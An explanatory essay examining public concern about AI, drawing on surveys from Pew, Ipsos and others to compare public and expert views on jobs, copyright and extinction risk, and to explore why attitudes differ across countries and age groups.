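People can't worry about a risk they have never heard of. Only 18% of respondents in the British survey knew that governments might use AI to decide who is eligible for welfare benefits, while 61% had heard of large language models such as ChatGPT. The Dutch child benefit scandal showed how badly an algorithm can harm families who depend on public money. Concern about this use of AI is probably too low in Britain, and more news coverage would bring it more in line with the risk.

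Many people also think AI is a bigger danger to others than to themselves. When Eom and colleagues asked people to rate AI's risk on a five-point scale, 48.6% chose one of the two highest ratings for society, but only 24.1% did so for themselves. Communications of the ACM reports a similar gap in a Pew survey about work, in which 62% expected AI to have a major impact on workers and 28% expected one on themselves.

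People can consistently call AI a serious risk for society and expect to keep their own jobs. If one worker in ten were going to lose their job to AI, everyone could reasonably call that a serious risk, and nine in ten would be right to think they would keep theirs. However, most of those who lose their jobs may have expected to keep them too. Such answers could also mean that people get their concern from the news instead of from their own lives.

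### Does using AI reassure people?

About half of Americans had used a chatbot by February 2026, up from a third in August 2024, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Over roughly the same period, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI barely changed. If fear of AI came from ignorance, it should have faded as more people got to know the technology.

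Young adults are an even clearer case. McClain and Park note that most adults under 30 use chatbots, and that they are as likely to say these tools hurt their creativity as help it. Concern has also risen fastest in this age group. Familiarity has not reassured them and may have given them more specific complaints.

The experts' answers, by contrast, suggest that experience may reduce concern. In the Pew surveys, 98% of the experts had used a chatbot, and only 15% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 51% of the public. But people who enjoy a technology are more likely to make a career of it, so the experts' enthusiasm may have come before their experience. Among those who had used a chatbot, the experts were also more likely to find it extremely or very helpful (61%, compared with 33% of the public).

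People can be both enthusiastic and worried about AI. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77.3% of respondents agreed that they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 69.6% agreed that they felt worried about the risks, so at least 46.9% must have agreed with both statements. Across 32 countries, Ipsos found that people under 35 were the age group most likely to be excited about AI (56%) and also the most likely to be nervous about it (52%). People who use AI every day may be more uneasy because they see more clearly what it can do.

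Chatbots are also only a small part of people's contact with AI. Pew found that 79% of experts thought Americans interact with AI at least several times a day, but 27% of the public thought they did so themselves. Contact with AI can't reassure or worry people who don't notice it, such as rejected job applicants who don't know that a hiring program screened them.

### How much worry is reasonable?

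Judging whether people worry too much requires a standard, usually expert opinion. On jobs, expert opinion does not suggest that the public is simply too frightened.

| Expect AI to mean fewer jobs over 20 years | US public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 64% | 39% |
| Cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| Truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| Musicians | 45% | 35% |
| Teachers | 43% | 31% |
| Doctors | 28% | 18% |

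The public was more pessimistic than the experts about jobs overall, but much less worried about truck drivers' jobs. Only 19% of the public thought AI could already drive people around better than a professional driver, compared with 51% of the experts. If the experts are right, many people worry too much about riding in driverless cars and too little about how driverless trucks will affect employment.

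Both groups gave these answers in 2024, and AI systems have since learned to do long office and programming tasks. The experts' forecast may be out of date, and the 71% of Americans who said in 2026 that they expected fewer jobs may have judged better than the experts did. The missing white-collar jobs reported by the Burning Glass Institute lend the public's view some support. But the forecast covers 20 years, so no one will know for a long time who was right.

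Experts also have their own interests. Loakman and Lin asked 76 people who work on AI and 212 members of the public whether companies should be able to train models on public data without the copyright holders' consent. Of the public, 90% were against it and 4% in favour, while 64% of the practitioners were against it and 31% in favour. Loakman and Lin suggest a conflict of interest, since such data can speed up practitioners' research and advance their careers. They recruited through university mailing lists and social media, so their percentages are rough. In O'Donovan and colleagues' much larger survey, only a quarter of researchers thought companies should be free to train on any public text or images.

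Researchers disagree about whether the public is too worried. In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers who worked for companies were more likely than others to say that people worry too much about AI's risks. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey, concludes that researchers tend to hold a deficit model of the public. Modhvadia thinks this model underestimates people, who can form sensible views about how AI might affect society without knowing the technical details.

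Experts' estimates of the risk of human extinction differ too widely to serve as a standard, but people's answers can still be checked for consistency. In Jain's poll, a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not treat AI as a top issue. Those two answers are hard to reconcile, whatever the true risk is. These voters may think nothing can be done or that the danger is far off, or they may not have meant "likely" very seriously.

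### Why are people in Asia and Latin America more excited?

Differences between countries are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the risk explanation. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that people in Asia and Latin America are on average more likely to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks and to be excited about products that use it, while people in Europe and North America are more likely to be nervous. Much of the technology is the same everywhere, including flaws such as chatbots inventing facts. If public concern were a direct response to the technology's risks, it ought to vary much less.

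The gap between richer and developing countries predates ChatGPT. Brauner and colleagues describe a 2021 study of more than 10,000 people in eight countries, in which people in richer countries mostly expressed worry and futuristic expectations, while those in developing countries were more enthusiastic. Part of the gap may come from how pollsters find respondents. Ipsos conducts these surveys online, and where many people lack internet access, those who answer tend to be richer, better educated and more urban than the rest of the population.

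If the rest of the gap is real, the media are one possible cause. Chinese news outlets answer to a government that promotes AI, so their readers may see fewer alarming stories. But a controlled press can't explain the excitement in Latin America, where many newspapers are free to criticise AI. Films are an even less likely cause, because the *Terminator* series was popular in Asia and Latin America too. A proper test would compare the tone of coverage with public opinion in each country, but most studies of AI coverage have looked only at rich countries.

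The evidence for the role of economic prospects is more direct. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) found that excitement tended to be highest in countries where the most people thought AI would help the economy, such as Thailand and Indonesia. A young accountant in a fast-growing economy may see AI as a way to catch up, while one in Chicago may see it as a threat to her job. However, people who like AI for any reason will probably also say it is good for the economy, so the correlation doesn't prove that economic hopes cause the excitement.

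People in these countries may also use AI more. ISCA, the professional body for accountants in Singapore, reports that more than 80% of respondents in China, India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates use AI to simplify tasks, and that adoption is lower in the United States and Europe. That would suggest that experience reassures people, but the opposite has happened among young Americans. Perhaps using AI reassures people who expect to gain from it and worries those who expect it to replace them.

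Trust in government may also affect how much people worry about AI, since those who believe that officials will catch dangerous products have less reason to fear them. The Next Web reports that 67% of Americans don't trust their government to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a survey of 25 countries, found that more people trusted their own country or the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China.

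Within the United States, though, trust in government seems to make little difference to concern about AI. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Yet a year later, when Eom and colleagues asked about AI's risk to society, 47.0% of Republicans and 48.7% of Democrats chose one of the two highest ratings. The presidency changed hands between the two surveys, which may have changed who trusted the government, so the comparison is only suggestive.

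National attitudes can also change fairly quickly, so deep cultural differences alone are a poor explanation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 points in France. Both countries remained less optimistic than parts of Asia and Latin America.

The risk explanation can still account for these differences if people respond to the balance of harms and benefits where they live. Losing an office job to AI is a bigger danger in a country with many office jobs, and a medical chatbot is more useful to someone who lives a day's journey from a doctor. People in Indonesia and the United States could then disagree about AI and both be judging their own situation correctly. But human extinction would be equally bad for everyone, so if people in one country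 fear it more than people in another, the size of the risk can't be the reason.
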